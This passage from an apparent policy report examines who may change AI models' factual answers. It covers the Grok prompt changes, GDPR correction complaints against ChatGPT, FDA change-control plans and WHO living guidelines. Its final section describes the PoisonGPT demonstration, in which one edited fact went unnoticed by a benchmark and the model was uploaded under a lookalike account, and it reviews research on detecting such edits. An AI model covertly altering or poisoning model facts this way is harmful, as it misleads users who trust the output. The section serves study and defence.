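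Neither company offered a real way to appeal. Jefeng, a visitor to R1 1776's page, asked in *Are you considering open-sourcing the training data?* whether Perplexity would release the data, and had received no answer when the page was saved a day later. Complaints about Grok on X sometimes led to changes, but only if Musk noticed them and agreed.

The companies' interests also differed. Perplexity stood to gain customers, but the 300 topics were not about Perplexity. The February instruction to Grok concerned xAI's owner, Elon Musk, and the later changes followed his publicly stated opinions. Musk would be entitled to have a real error about himself fixed, but because he has a conflict of interest, his word or his employees' word isn't enough evidence that there was an error.

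### The case for letting companies decide

Someone has to make these decisions, because a model has no neutral state to return to. The company already shaped its answers by choosing the training text. There are good reasons to leave most of the decisions to the company. It understands its own system, customers and courts can hold it responsible, and a government would have even larger stakes in many of the disputed facts.

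Companies can also act quickly. *Elon Musk's X changes Grok chatbot* (Fernando, 2024) reports that X changed Grok in August 2024 after state officials complained that it was spreading election misinformation. When Grok began praising Hitler, xAI could take it offline before any panel of outside experts could have met. People who dislike one company's choices can also switch to another company's model. Chan gives the example of parents who switch after reading how a company intends its model to treat children. Competition also led to R1 1776, which a rule requiring the original developer's consent would probably have prevented.

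All of these arguments have limits. It is hard to hold a company responsible when it blames a change on an employee it won't name, as xAI did twice in three months. A company can introduce an error as quickly as it can correct one, and the February instruction presumably took no longer to add than to remove. Competition works only if customers can see what they are choosing between, and seven of the nine developers in the Future of Life Institute's comparison keep their system prompts secret. People who read Grok's replies under other people's posts on X haven't chosen Grok. Customers may also prefer a chatbot that agrees with them, in which case companies would compete by telling each political audience what it already believes.

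The need for speed justifies changing an answer before outsiders approve it, but not keeping the reason secret afterwards. DiResta proposes that companies disclose when they have adjusted a model by hand in response to the news, a regulator or an executive. Under that rule, xAI would have disclosed that Musk had asked for the overnight fix. Chan wants companies to report how well their models follow the companies' own written rules, and suggests making a named employee responsible. He concedes that a company could misreport its results or write vague rules that are easy to satisfy.

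Such disclosure would be enough for most changes to factual answers. But when a change concerns the owner, or the owner has demanded it, someone outside the company should also see the evidence for it, before the change if there is time or soon afterwards if not. This would have been easier for Perplexity, which had already given away the model and could have published the 300 topics and the sources of its answers as well.

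## The legal right to have a false statement about oneself corrected

Elon Musk could get Grok's answers about himself changed because he ran the company that made it. Most people have to ask the developer for a correction, and in Europe they have a legal right to one. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, also applies in Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein. It requires companies to keep the information they process about people accurate and to correct errors on request. A company can easily correct an entry in a customer database, but regulators have yet to decide what correcting a language model means.

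### A birthday and a murder

When Max Schrems, an Austrian lawyer and privacy campaigner, asked ChatGPT for his date of birth, it repeatedly gave the wrong one. He asked OpenAI to correct or delete the date, and the company replied that it could not make the correction. It could block the date from answers to prompts containing his name, but only by blocking all other information about him too. According to noyb's *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can’t correct it* (2024), OpenAI also failed to disclose what data it held about him or where the data came from. In April 2024 noyb, a privacy group that Schrems founded, complained to the Austrian regulator on behalf of an unnamed public figure. Schrems confirmed to Fortune (2024) that he was the complainant.

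Arve Hjalmar Holmen is a Norwegian who has never held public office or faced a criminal charge. When he asked ChatGPT who he was, it produced a false story that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to kill the third and received a 21-year prison sentence. The story included his correct home town and number of sons. noyb (2025) complained to the Norwegian regulator in March 2025. noyb wants OpenAI to delete the output, fine-tune the model to give accurate results about Holmen, and stop or limit its use of his data during the investigation. It also suggests a fine.

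Nobody outside OpenAI knows why ChatGPT produced this answer. The group published a screenshot but not the rest of the chat, in which Holmen had also asked about his brother. The Decoder could not get ChatGPT or four other chatbots to repeat the claim. A developer will struggle to find an error that appears only sometimes, and the person concerned will struggle to check that it has gone.

### What the law requires

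The accuracy principle in Article 5 of the GDPR requires personal data to be accurate and, where necessary, up to date. Even if nobody complains, a company must take "every reasonable step" to erase or rectify without delay any data that are inaccurate given the purposes for which it uses them. Article 16 gives people the right to have inaccurate data about them rectified and incomplete data completed, for example by adding a statement of their own. Neither article requires proof that the error caused harm or that the company was careless.

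Warning users that ChatGPT makes mistakes is useful but "not sufficient to comply with the data accuracy principle", a task force of the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together national privacy regulators, concluded in a preliminary report in May 2024, as quoted in ITPro's *ChatGPT answers still can’t be trusted as EU regulators cite GDPR non-compliance*. The task force was considering an argument a developer could make, that a chatbot is meant to generate plausible text, not to keep records about people, and that it warns users about mistakes. It reasoned that users will probably take ChatGPT's answers as accurate anyway.

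In both complaints, the best correction may be for ChatGPT to say that it doesn't know. Schrems's group objects that ChatGPT gave a date of birth when it should have told users that it lacked the information. Training the true date into the model would fix the error but make his birthday available to every user. Holmen has no evident need for ChatGPT to hold an accurate biography of him either.

### Whether a model holds personal data

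Regulators disagree about whether a trained model contains any personal data to correct. In July 2024 Hamburg's data protection authority argued in a discussion paper that a model does not, because training breaks text into fragments and keeps only numerical relations between them. On this view, people can demand corrections to a chatbot's output but not to the model itself.

The EDPB took a different position that December, in an opinion requested by the Irish regulator. It advised regulators to judge each model separately, and to treat a model trained on personal data as anonymous only if the chance of extracting that data, through either a deliberate attack or ordinary questions, is insignificant.

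This test suits memorised facts better than invented ones. If a model reliably gives a private person's real address, it has in some sense stored the address. But Holmen was never convicted of murder, so OpenAI's training text presumably contained no record of a conviction, and the model may have put the story together as it wrote. Jansen argues in *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals* (2026) that whether an invented statement about an identifiable person is personal data depends on whether it appears factual or fictional. ChatGPT presented Holmen's conviction as fact, so the statement would count as personal data under this argument. The dispute over whether the model stored the statement therefore matters mainly for what OpenAI has to change.

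### Blocking, searching and retraining

**Blocking** stops a chatbot from answering questions about a person or writing their name. In late 2024, users found that ChatGPT broke off its replies before writing certain names, including Brian Hood. ChatGPT had earlier described Hood, an Australian mayor, as having gone to prison for bribery, when he had helped to expose it. The block suppressed the true story as well as the false one, and it affected anyone else called Brian Hood.

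OpenAI blocked ChatGPT's answers about the Polish security researcher Lukasz Olejnik, although he had not requested this. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, OpenAI then told him that it could not correct the errors. His complaint proposes a filter that would check ChatGPT's answers against a database of corrections, so that ChatGPT could give the right answer instead of none. However, OpenAI would have to keep a list of people and the false claims about them, which is itself sensitive information.

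**Adding a web search** gives the model better information to work from. After OpenAI made ChatGPT search the internet when users ask who someone is, it stopped calling Holmen a murderer, according to noyb's *AI hallucinations* (2025). But a business that uses the same model without search in its own product could still get the old answer.

**Changing the weights** could correct the model's answer even without a search. The complaint asks for this through fine-tuning, but noyb also argues that Holmen can't be certain the output is gone unless OpenAI retrains the entire model. The worry is reasonable, since such changes can fail when a question is reworded. They could also damage related facts, which could affect what the model tells users about other people.

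The table shows what each remedy achieves on the two readings of the law.

| Remedy | If the law covers only the chatbot's answers | If it also covers the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking | Stops the false statement but doesn't correct it | Not enough |
| Web search | Enough if the search runs and finds accurate pages | Not enough |
| Correction filter | Enough if it also catches reworded questions | Not enough |
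| Changing the weights | Enough if the new answer holds | Enough if no version of the false answer remains |

The privacy group takes the stricter reading, arguing that the GDPR applies to data inside a company as much as to data the company shares, so OpenAI can't hide a false statement while continuing to process it. OpenAI's offer to block the statement makes sense only on the narrower reading, and even then blocking is closer to erasure than to rectification. The law firm William Fry notes that the task force also saw OpenAI encouraging people to ask for erasure because rectification is technically difficult.

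The narrower reading is more workable. A regulator can test a chatbot's answers but cannot reliably inspect the weights for a false claim about one man, and retraining a leading model after each complaint would hardly be a "reasonable step". But the test must cover reworded questions and the versions sold to businesses, or a company could pass it by fixing one sentence in one app.

### What regulators have decided

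By late 2026, regulators had not ruled on either complaint. The Austrian authority first tried to settle the one about Schrems's birthday. According to noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, that complaint went to a complaint-handling unit at Ireland's Data Protection Commission in January 2025. Ireland leads on OpenAI because its European base is in Dublin. The case list in noyb's *Artificial Intelligence* still showed the complaint as pending two years and five months after filing. Ireland had also taken over Holmen's complaint by June 2025, and noyb listed it as pending after 20 months.

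Italy's regulator came closest to a decision. In March 2023 it temporarily stopped ChatGPT from processing Italians' data, and one of its conditions for lifting the restriction was a way for people to request rectification or erasure. In November 2024 it fined OpenAI €15 million, but not for inaccuracy. Chiara (2025) explains in *Italian DPA Fines OpenAI for GDPR Non-Compliance* that the regulator considered the accuracy breach to be continuing and sent that part of the case to Ireland. On 18 March 2026 the Court of Rome annulled the fine because the whole case should have gone to Ireland. The court did not rule on whether OpenAI had broken the law, according to ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority’s order* (2026).

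Poland's regulator had been investigating Olejnik's complaint since September 2023 (TechCrunch, 2025). Newman's *OpenAI's ChatGPT to face data protection decision in Poland in coming weeks* (2025) reported that the regulator's president expected a decision within weeks. Ten months later, Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) found that no other European regulator had published a final decision about ChatGPT's launch period. It added that the regulators achieved a good deal without one, since OpenAI changed its privacy notice and let people opt out of training within weeks of Italy's restriction.

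Most of this now depends on Ireland. The Data Protection Commission's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) has sections on transparency, legal basis, the right to object, data minimisation, children and automated decisions, but none on accuracy or rectification. The report covers the commission's informal supervision of companies, so it gives little indication of how the complaints will end.

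Canada has made a little more progress on procedure. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026), conducted with three provincial regulators, examined whether people could correct information about themselves. According to Dataconomy, OpenAI committed to clarifying within six months how users can contest the accuracy of ChatGPT's answers. Knowing where to send a complaint will help people, but OpenAI must also be able to act on it.

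### Two American lawsuits

The United States has no general right to rectification, so someone a chatbot has described falsely usually has to sue for defamation. They must show that the false statement reached someone else and that the company was at fault, and often that the statement caused harm. Holmen would probably have failed the first requirement, because he asked the question himself and there is no public evidence that anyone else saw the answer.

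In 2023 Mark Walters, a radio host in Georgia, sued OpenAI over a false statement by ChatGPT that he had been accused of embezzling money from a gun-rights group. The statement appeared when a journalist, Fred Riehl, asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit. In May 2025 a Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI. She found that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the statement as fact, since Riehl had received warnings about ChatGPT's limits and soon established that the statement was wrong. She also found that Walters had suffered no damage and had not shown that OpenAI was at fault. He could not recover punitive damages because he had never asked for a correction.

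The judge and the European task force gave warnings very different weight. Both positions are defensible because the laws have different aims. Defamation law compensates people for harm to their reputation, which a warning can prevent. The GDPR's accuracy principle requires the data itself to be correct, and a warning doesn't make a false statement true. Under the GDPR, Walters could have demanded a correction without showing any harm.

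Robby Starbuck, an American activist who campaigns against corporate diversity programmes, complained to Meta in August 2024 and asked for a correction after its chatbot falsely linked him to the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. He sued in April 2025, alleging that the false claims had continued. Joel Kaplan, a senior Meta executive, apologised publicly and acknowledged that the company's fix had not addressed the underlying problem. Starbuck and Meta settled in August 2025, and he became an adviser to the company on ideological and political bias in its AI.

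Starbuck was entitled to have the false claim about him removed. His advisory role at Meta went further and gave him a say in how its chatbot treats subjects that have nothing to do with him. Meta may have wanted political advice from someone outside the company, but being the subject of an error doesn't make someone an expert on bias. The public also can't tell which answers, if any, changed on his advice. A regulator's order to correct one statement would have been narrower and easier to check.

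### Disputed facts about public figures

A right of correction works unusually well for birth dates, because one document can prove the date and nobody has a legitimate interest in the wrong one. But public figures also object to statements that are true or that no single document can settle. "Donald Trump lost the 2020 election" is a statement about an identifiable person, and he rejects it. Robert F. Kennedy Jr. has denied being anti-vaccine, although his record supports the description. If an objection were enough to require a correction, every politician could obtain the kind of protection that Grok's prompt briefly gave Musk.

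The EU's highest court considered a similar problem with search engines in 2022, in *TU and RE v Google*. Two people connected with a group of investment companies wanted Google to remove links to articles that criticised the companies. The court held that the two people had to show the information was manifestly inaccurate, using whatever evidence they could reasonably provide, but did not need to win a court case first. Google did not have to investigate the facts itself. If the evidence was inconclusive, Google could keep the links until a court or regulator decided, but it had to add a warning once it knew of legal proceedings about the articles' accuracy.

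This approach would work for most claims about public figures in a chatbot's answers. Someone wrongly described as a convicted criminal could send a court record and get a correction, while someone who dislikes an accurate description would have no evidence to send. Developers should arguably have a greater duty to make corrections than search engines do, because a chatbot writes the statement itself. Developers can also change the wording of an answer, whereas a search engine can only keep or remove a link. For example, if an employee has accused a minister of fraud and the minister denies it, the answer can include both the accusation and the denial, and be accurate whoever is telling the truth.

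The right to have incomplete data completed gives the minister a reason to ask for the denial to appear. But a denial shouldn't carry the same weight once the matter is settled, as the 2020 election result is.

Corrections also affect what other people can find out. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada acknowledges that limits on ChatGPT may restrict its users' freedom of expression, and that regulators have to weigh this against privacy. There is almost nothing to weigh in Holmen's case, because the public has no interest in a murder that never happened, but voters have a strong interest in knowing about a fraud accusation against a minister and the evidence for it.

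Temporary measures matter because decisions take so long. The restriction sought in Holmen's complaint would probably block answers about him until the regulator decides. That would be reasonable for a private person, but a candidate facing a well-sourced corruption allegation could request the same restriction a month before an election. If the complaint took as long as Schrems's has, the block would last well beyond the vote. While a candidate's complaint is pending, the chatbot should keep reporting the allegation with its sources and note that the candidate disputes it, unless the candidate can show that it is plainly false.

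## Procedures for approving updates: device regulators, living guidelines and Wikipedia

The privacy complaints against OpenAI began after ChatGPT had given false answers, and some have gone years without a decision. Other institutions revise factual claims routinely, under settled rules about who may make a change and what evidence it needs. The FDA lets makers of medical AI get future changes approved in advance. A WHO panel revises the organization's advice on COVID-19 drugs as trial results come out. Wikipedia lets almost anyone edit a medical article immediately or undo someone else's edit. Nobody designed these procedures for chatbots, but we can test how each would handle a change in a drug recommendation.

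### The advice on remdesivir

The FDA approved the antiviral drug remdesivir for hospital patients with COVID-19 in October 2020, largely because patients in one trial recovered in 10 days instead of 15. Four weeks later, a WHO panel advised against giving it to any of these patients because there was "currently no evidence that it improves survival", as RAPS's *WHO backs off on remdesivir* reports. The panel added that it had not shown the drug to be useless.

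The advice changed twice in 2022. European Medical Journal's *Update to WHO's Living Guideline on Drugs for COVID-19* describes the April revision, and NDTV describes the September one. All four recommendations in the table are conditional, so the right choice can differ between patients.

| Date | Patients | WHO advice |
|---|---|---|
| November 2020 | Anyone in hospital | Against |
| April 2022 | Mild or moderate illness, highest risk of hospital admission | For |
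| September 2022 | Severe illness, such as very low blood oxygen | For |
| September 2022 | Critical illness, such as needing a ventilator | Against |

New trial results led to both revisions. In a study of 562 high-risk patients outside hospital, published in December 2021, 0.7% of those given remdesivir were hospitalized or died, compared with 5.3% of those given a placebo. The final results of the WHO's Solidarity trial came out in May 2022. Among patients who were on oxygen but not a ventilator, 14.6% of those given remdesivir died, compared with 16.3% of those not given it. Among patients already on a ventilator, the death rate was slightly higher with remdesivir, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

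By October 2022, a hospital's model that had learned "the WHO advises against remdesivir" in 2020 was wrong about two groups of patients but still right about a third, those on ventilators. Changing its answer to "the WHO recommends remdesivir" would have made it wrong about the third group instead.

### Changes that the FDA approves in advance

The maker of a medical device normally has to return to the FDA before making any change that could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness. That rule suits a pacemaker better than software that its maker retrains every few months. Under a 2022 law, a maker can submit a *predetermined change control plan* along with the device (Congressional Research Service, *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, 2026). If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can make the changes it describes without asking again.

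The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that the plan have three parts. The *description of modifications* lists each planned change and how the device should perform afterwards. The *modification protocol* explains how the maker will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release the update, and sets in advance the results the new version must achieve. The *impact assessment* weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the maker will control the risks.

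The 2024 edition of the FDA's guidance gives the example of intensive-care software that sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The maker wants to retrain it to give fewer false alarms without missing many more emergencies. The FDA leaves the numbers blank, so suppose the original version catches 90% of emergencies and the plan allows a loss of at most three percentage points, which sets a floor of 87%. The retrained version catches 89.5%. If the test included 1,000 emergencies, the 95% confidence interval runs from 87.6% to 91.4%. The whole interval is above the floor, so the maker can release the update, provided false alarms have also fallen significantly. If the test included only 200 emergencies, the interval extends down to about 85%, and the update fails. The maker has to set the floor before it sees the results, so it can't lower it afterwards to let a disappointing update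 pass.

In the same example, the retrained software turns out to predict instability before it begins. The maker can't advertise this without a new submission, because the plan did not cover it. A maker also needs new approval if it makes a planned change but departs from the protocol, for instance by testing the software against a different reference standard. Changing the plan itself, or the patients or conditions the device is for, usually requires new approval too. The FDA can take legal action, including seizure, against a maker that ignores its plan.

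The FDA's examples mostly concern accuracy and compatible equipment, and a revised guideline does not fit them well. In 2021 no maker could have planned to "recommend remdesivir for severe COVID-19", because nobody knew the trials would support it. A maker might have planned more generally to replace the old advice whenever the WHO revised a recommendation, and to release the update only if the model got at least 95% of a set of patient cases right. The FDA would have needed to agree that this plan was specific enough.

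Even then, the plan might have covered only one of the two revisions. The September 2022 advice was for patients in hospital, so the maker of a tool authorised for hospital use could have added it within weeks. The April advice was for people with milder illness, most of them at home. The FDA believes that changes under a plan should generally stay within a device's approved uses, so the maker would probably have needed a new submission for it. The agency aims to decide on most such submissions within 90 days, not counting time spent waiting for the maker.

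### Why general chatbots mostly fall outside

Only a medical device can have such a plan, and most chatbots aren't legally devices. Software counts as a device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. The FDA's *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024) notes that foundation models, the general-purpose models on which other companies build products, are generally not intended for this. A company can say that it sells a general assistant, even if millions of people ask its chatbot about their medicines.

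The law also exempts software that gives health professionals recommendations if they can independently review the basis for those recommendations. According to Haynes Boone's *A New Era for Clinical Decision Support Software*, the aim must be that professionals do not rely primarily on the software when they decide about a patient. The FDA revised its guidance on this exemption in January 2026, but the law firm Frier Levitt notes that the new version doesn't directly address medical chatbots. The exemption doesn't cover advice to patients, so a company that marketed a chatbot to diagnose them would probably be selling a device.

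By June 2026 the FDA had authorised about 1,450 AI devices, most for reading medical images and for heart and brain conditions. According to the Congressional Research Service, none appeared to use generative AI, the kind that writes text or makes images. In March the agency gave a patient-facing application from RecovryAI a "breakthrough" designation, which speeds up review but doesn't authorise sale.

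In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI in medical devices. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the paper does not settle which generative software counts as a device. The agency asked how a device maker should notice and respond when another company updates the model its product uses. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes a possible "master file", in which a model's developer could confidentially give the FDA information for device makers to cite in their applications. Device makers would still have to evaluate the finished device.

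If a hospital tool runs on a general model and the model's developer retrains it, the tool's advice on remdesivir could change even if the tool's maker does nothing. Lenz (2026) writes in *Regulating a Moving Target* that current quality rules require new testing when a maker changes a design, but a generative model's performance may drift without any single change that would trigger a test. She thinks change control plans could help.

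These ideas are far from being rules. The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* states that it is neither draft nor final guidance, and it doesn't address whether the agency has the legal power to do what the paper discusses. The FDA had received more than 500 comments by November, with widely differing advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. The agency first proposed change control plans in 2019 and did not finish its guidance on them for AI devices until December 2024.

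### A guideline that changes with the trials

Many guideline committees revise a whole document at once every few years. With a *living guideline*, committees update one recommendation at a time, when the evidence for it changes. The WHO began its living guideline on COVID-19 drugs in September 2020, and *Therapeutics and COVID-19* (2025) is a recent edition. Guidelines need a routine way to update recommendations because trials overturn a fair share of the established practices they test.

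The panel that considered remdesivir in 2020 had 28 specialists in clinical care, 4 patients and an ethicist, according to Hayes. *A living WHO guideline on drugs for covid-19* (2020) names Agarwal and Hunt with their roles, so readers can see that Beverley Hunt was a clinical chair for the work on remdesivir. Patients have a useful role on the panel because trials can measure how many days of illness a drug saves, but not whether recovering sooner is worth several trips to a clinic for a drip.

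Separate researchers pool the trials and keep the analysis up to date, using network meta-analysis, which compares several treatments at once, including pairs that no trial has compared directly. The panel then uses a method called GRADE to rate the certainty of the evidence as high, moderate, low or very low (WHO, 2021). Evidence from randomised trials starts at high, and evidence from observational studies usually starts at low. The panel lowers the rating if the studies have design flaws, disagree with one another, tested different patients from those the advice is for, are too small to give a precise answer, or seem to be missing unpublished results. It can raise the rating, for instance when an effect is very large. Observational evidence like that behind the old advice on preventive hormones would therefore usually have started at low certainty, regardless of how many doctors believed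 it.

The panel decides separately whether a recommendation should be strong or conditional, taking into account harms, cost, and what patients are likely to want. This depends on how many people a drug would help as well as on the percentage by which it reduces a risk. If $b$ is the risk without treatment and $RR$ is the risk with treatment divided by the risk without it, the number of people per 1,000 who avoid a bad outcome is

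$$1000 \times b \times (1 - RR)$$

In the 2021 trial of remdesivir outside hospital, the baseline risk $b$ was 5.3% and the relative risk $RR$ was about 0.13, so the drug prevented hospitalisation or death in about 46 of every 1,000 people. Among healthy young people with a risk of 0.5%, the same relative effect would help only about 4 in 1,000, and all 1,000 would need the drip. It therefore made sense to recommend the drug only for people at the highest risk, and a model that dropped this restriction would recommend it to many people who hardly needed it.

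The WHO identified no conflicts of interest among the panel's members in 2021, and *Therapeutics for COVID-19* also describes the panel as unconflicted. But the WHO itself had an interest in the 2020 evidence on remdesivir, because it ran the Solidarity trial, which supplied most of the patients, and then convened the panel that judged the evidence. Gilead, which sells the drug, publicly objected that the WHO had ignored trials showing faster recovery. Gilead's financial interest was much larger, and the published analysis let outsiders check both sides' claims.

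According to *A living WHO guideline on drugs for covid-19 (2020-2023)*, the panel usually considers a drug when the WHO judges that there is enough evidence to make a recommendation. No fixed number of trials is required. In 2021 the panel had 16 trials of ivermectin, a drug for parasites that many people were taking for COVID-19, but they included only 2,407 participants and left a great deal of uncertainty. The WHO updated its advice on ivermectin after further trials. A single trial was enough for the panel to advise against using the antiviral VV116 outside research. This flexibility is sensible, since one good trial can be more informative than many poor ones, but it gives the WHO's staff control over timing. They could protect a favoured recommendation by not asking the panel to reconsider it.

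Each remdesivir revision came about four months after the main new trial results. That is quick for a guideline, though the FDA extended its approval of remdesivir to patients outside hospital in January 2022, only a month after the first of those results.

### Wikipedia's rules for medical sources

Wikipedia's volunteers have written a guideline on which sources medical articles may rely on. It favours systematic reviews, recent specialist textbooks, and guidelines from national or international expert bodies. Editors should generally avoid citing individual trials for claims about a treatment, because a volunteer who picks one trial out of many can support almost any claim. They should also prefer reviews from the past five years or so. The guideline also excludes most newspaper reports of medical breakthroughs.

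Under these rules, the editors of the article on remdesivir should not have used the December 2021 trial by itself to say that the drug keeps people out of hospital. They could have said so in April 2022, when the WHO revised its guideline. An edit takes a minute, but Wikipedia is slower to update than that suggests because its editors should wait for someone else to assess the evidence. The editors could also report a regulator's decision on the day it happened, as a fact about the regulator. In late 2020, they could describe both the FDA's approval of remdesivir and the WHO's advice against it.

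Anyone can read a Wikipedia article's history, which shows when each edit was made, which account made it and exactly what changed. Another user can restore the earlier version with a click. Editors who disagree discuss the change on the article's public talk page and try to reach consensus. Administrators can lock a page or block a disruptive user, but they have no special authority over what the article says. The elected arbitration committee rules on editors' conduct and does not settle disputes about content.

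No Wikipedia editor has a duty to make any particular update. *Drug Safety in the Digital Age* (Hwang, Bourgeois and Seeger, 2014) examined Wikipedia articles on drugs that had received new FDA safety warnings. Volunteers had added the warning to 41% of the articles within two weeks, but 36% still lacked it more than a year later. Articles on drugs for common diseases were updated faster. A drug for a rare disease might have had none of the attention that remdesivir received in 2022.

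Openness doesn't prevent capture either. Paid editors must disclose who is paying them, but most editors use pseudonyms, and in 2015 volunteers on the English Wikipedia blocked 381 accounts linked to undisclosed paid editing. The problem was worse on the much smaller Croatian Wikipedia, where a group of nationalist administrators controlled the site for about a decade and distorted its history articles, even though every edit was public. A public log helps only if enough independent people read it and can act on what they find.

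### A body to judge falsehoods by AI

All these procedures approve changes to a device or a text. *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) proposed institutions to judge what AI systems say. One kind would test systems before release and certify those that met a standard of truthfulness. Another would rule on statements that systems made to the public after release, as a court or an ombudsman rules on complaints. The standards could begin as industry norms or become law.

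*Truthful AI* proposed that AI systems should avoid *negligent falsehoods*, statements that are unacceptably likely to be false when an AI system could feasibly have recognised this. The bodies judging these statements would not look for lies, because a lie depends on what the speaker believes and intends, which is hard to establish for a machine. They would need to know the evidence and what AI systems of the time could do. The standard could become stricter as systems improved.

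This standard works well for medical advice that changes, because it judges a statement by the evidence available when the chatbot made it. It would not have been negligent for a chatbot to tell a doctor in November 2020 that there was no good evidence of remdesivir saving lives, even though a later trial found fewer deaths among some patients. It would be negligent for a chatbot with access to the web to still warn against the drug for everyone in hospital today. A developer would have to keep up with new trial results but would not have to predict them.

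The proposal leaves open the hardest questions, which are how likely a falsehood must be before it is unacceptable and who sits on the body that decides. Evans and colleagues worried that political interests could capture the evaluation and use it for censorship and propaganda, and that early standards would set precedents for a time when AI systems produce far more of what people read. In 2025, for example, a body appointed by the US health secretary could have cited the CDC's revised page to rule that "vaccines do not cause autism" was a negligent falsehood. Several competing certifiers would be harder to capture than one, but developers might then choose the most lenient.

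Few later proposals deal with updating a model's factual knowledge. Most work on outside control of AI models concerns their values or their dangerous abilities. In 2023, for example, about 1,000 Americans helped Anthropic write principles for a model's behaviour, but they didn't decide which facts it should state. The FDA's questions about updates to underlying models come closest, but they apply only to medical devices. DiResta suggests that companies disclose changes they make by hand, which would let the public learn about an overwrite but wouldn't require anyone to approve it.

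### How each procedure would have changed the model

The table compares how each procedure, if applied to the hospital's model, would have handled the September 2022 revision. The last row is a guess, since no body like the one in *Truthful AI* has ruled on a drug recommendation.

| Procedure | Time to change | Who judges | How an outsider can object | How someone could capture it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
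| FDA change plan | Weeks if the plan covers it, months if not | FDA reviewers at the start, then the maker | Complain to the maker or the FDA | Influence the FDA's leaders, or test carelessly |
| WHO living guideline | About four months after the trial | Specialists, patients and an ethicist | Publish better evidence or find an error | Control which drugs the panel reviews, and when |
| Wikipedia | Minutes after the WHO's revision, or not at all | Volunteers | Edit the page or argue in public | Use undisclosed paid accounts or take over a small site |
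| Truthfulness body | Unknown | Certifiers and adjudicators | File a complaint | Choose its members |

The times can't simply be added up or ranked, because the procedures do different jobs. The WHO panel works out what doctors should do, but it doesn't check whether the hospital's model now recommends remdesivir for patients on ventilators. Under the FDA plan, the maker checks that its product still works after a change. Reviewers who approve the plan don't have to decide whether the drug helps patients, so a maker could follow its plan perfectly and still install bad advice if the guideline was bad.

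A hospital could combine these procedures. It could take advice and its grade of evidence from a living guideline, and agree in advance on the patient cases that the updated model must pass. It could publish each change with the reason for it, as Wikipedia does, so that a doctor or patient who spots a mistake can point to the exact edit. Unlike Wikipedia, the hospital should make a named person responsible for updates, or the advice on less common drugs may never change. Only the hospital should be able to undo an update, since a stranger should not be able to alter treatment advice even for a minute. A technical audit could check that the running model matches the published record.

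The hospital would still have to choose whose guideline to follow. If its plan named a single American body, the model would be exposed to political pressure like that which changed the CDC's autism page. Naming only the WHO would have made the model advise against remdesivir in November 2020, when the FDA had approved it and many American hospitals were giving it. Evidence supported both positions, since one trial had found faster recovery and the largest had found no clear effect on deaths. The plan should therefore also require that when major bodies disagree, the model stops giving a single recommendation and shows the doctor both, with the trials behind each, until someone with the relevant expertise has reviewed the conflict.

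## Detecting and recording changes to a model

A hospital that publishes every change to its model still needs to check that the model it runs matches the record. In 2023 the security company Mithril demonstrated the risk of not checking. In *PoisonGPT*, Huynh and Hardouin describe altering a single fact in GPT-J, an open-weight model from the research group EleutherAI, so that the model named Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the moon. They put the altered copy on Hugging Face, a popular site for sharing models, under an account name that differed from EleutherAI's by one letter.

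The altered model and the original scored within 0.1% of each other on ToxiGen, a standard test. ToxiGen is about hateful language, so the similar scores are not very surprising, but few general tests would have included a question about who landed on the moon either. According to a press report in the AI Incident Database, the page warned visitors that it did not belong to the real EleutherAI and was for research only, but did not mention the altered fact. Hugging Face disabled the page because Huynh and Hardouin announced that their model was malicious. Mithril had a commercial reason to raise the alarm, since it was developing a tool to trace where models come from, but Han and colleagues later got similar results with medical facts.

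### Altered models on public sites

In their paper on the risks of editing, Youssef and colleagues argue that model-sharing sites let altered models circulate unchecked. In their example, someone fine-tunes a model on news articles so that it summarises news unusually well, edits it to favour one political view, and uploads it. Users who test the summaries will find that the advertised improvement is real. To catch the edits, the site would have to confirm that the model was produced only by the described training.

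Youssef and colleagues also answer three objections. Some researchers doubt that editing is much use to an attacker, because it can damage the whole model. Youssef and colleagues reply that revised versions of ROME avoid the worst damage, which is true for small numbers of edits. After a thousand successive corrections in Yang and colleagues' tests, almost none still worked, but PoisonGPT needed only one edit.

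Most people use ChatGPT or Claude, whose developers control the weights, but journalists and organisations with confidential data often prefer to run open models themselves. Their readers may not know that a model helped to write the text. An employee could also tamper with a closed model. xAI twice blamed staff for unauthorised changes to Grok, though those changes were to its prompt rather than its weights.

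The remaining objection is that unedited models already produce falsehoods and prejudice, so editing adds nothing new. Youssef and colleagues answer that many tests for these problems look for patterns across a model's answers, and a targeted edit may not produce one. This is their best reply, and PoisonGPT illustrates it well. However, the misuse they document comes from researchers' experiments, so we don't know how many maliciously edited models people have downloaded.

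### Telling an edited fact from a learned one

The same group had already tested whether a program could recognise edited facts, in *Has this Fact been Edited?* (2024). They edited GPT-J and the smaller GPT-2 XL with four methods and two sets of facts, then trained a simple classifier on 126 examples, half of them edited. For each fact, the classifier received the model's internal vector at the end of the question and the probabilities of the 1,000 most likely next tokens.

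The researchers scored the classifier by F1, which combines the share of flagged facts that had been edited with the share of edited facts that the classifier flagged. Guessing scores about 50%. The classifier reached 98.0% for ROME edits to GPT-J but only 53.6% for MEND edits to GPT-2 XL. It worked almost as well on a further-trained version of GPT-2 XL as on the original. When the researchers trained it on one of the two sets of facts and tested it on the other, its scores for ROME stayed between 83% and 91%, but its scores for one other editing method fell as low as 6.8%.

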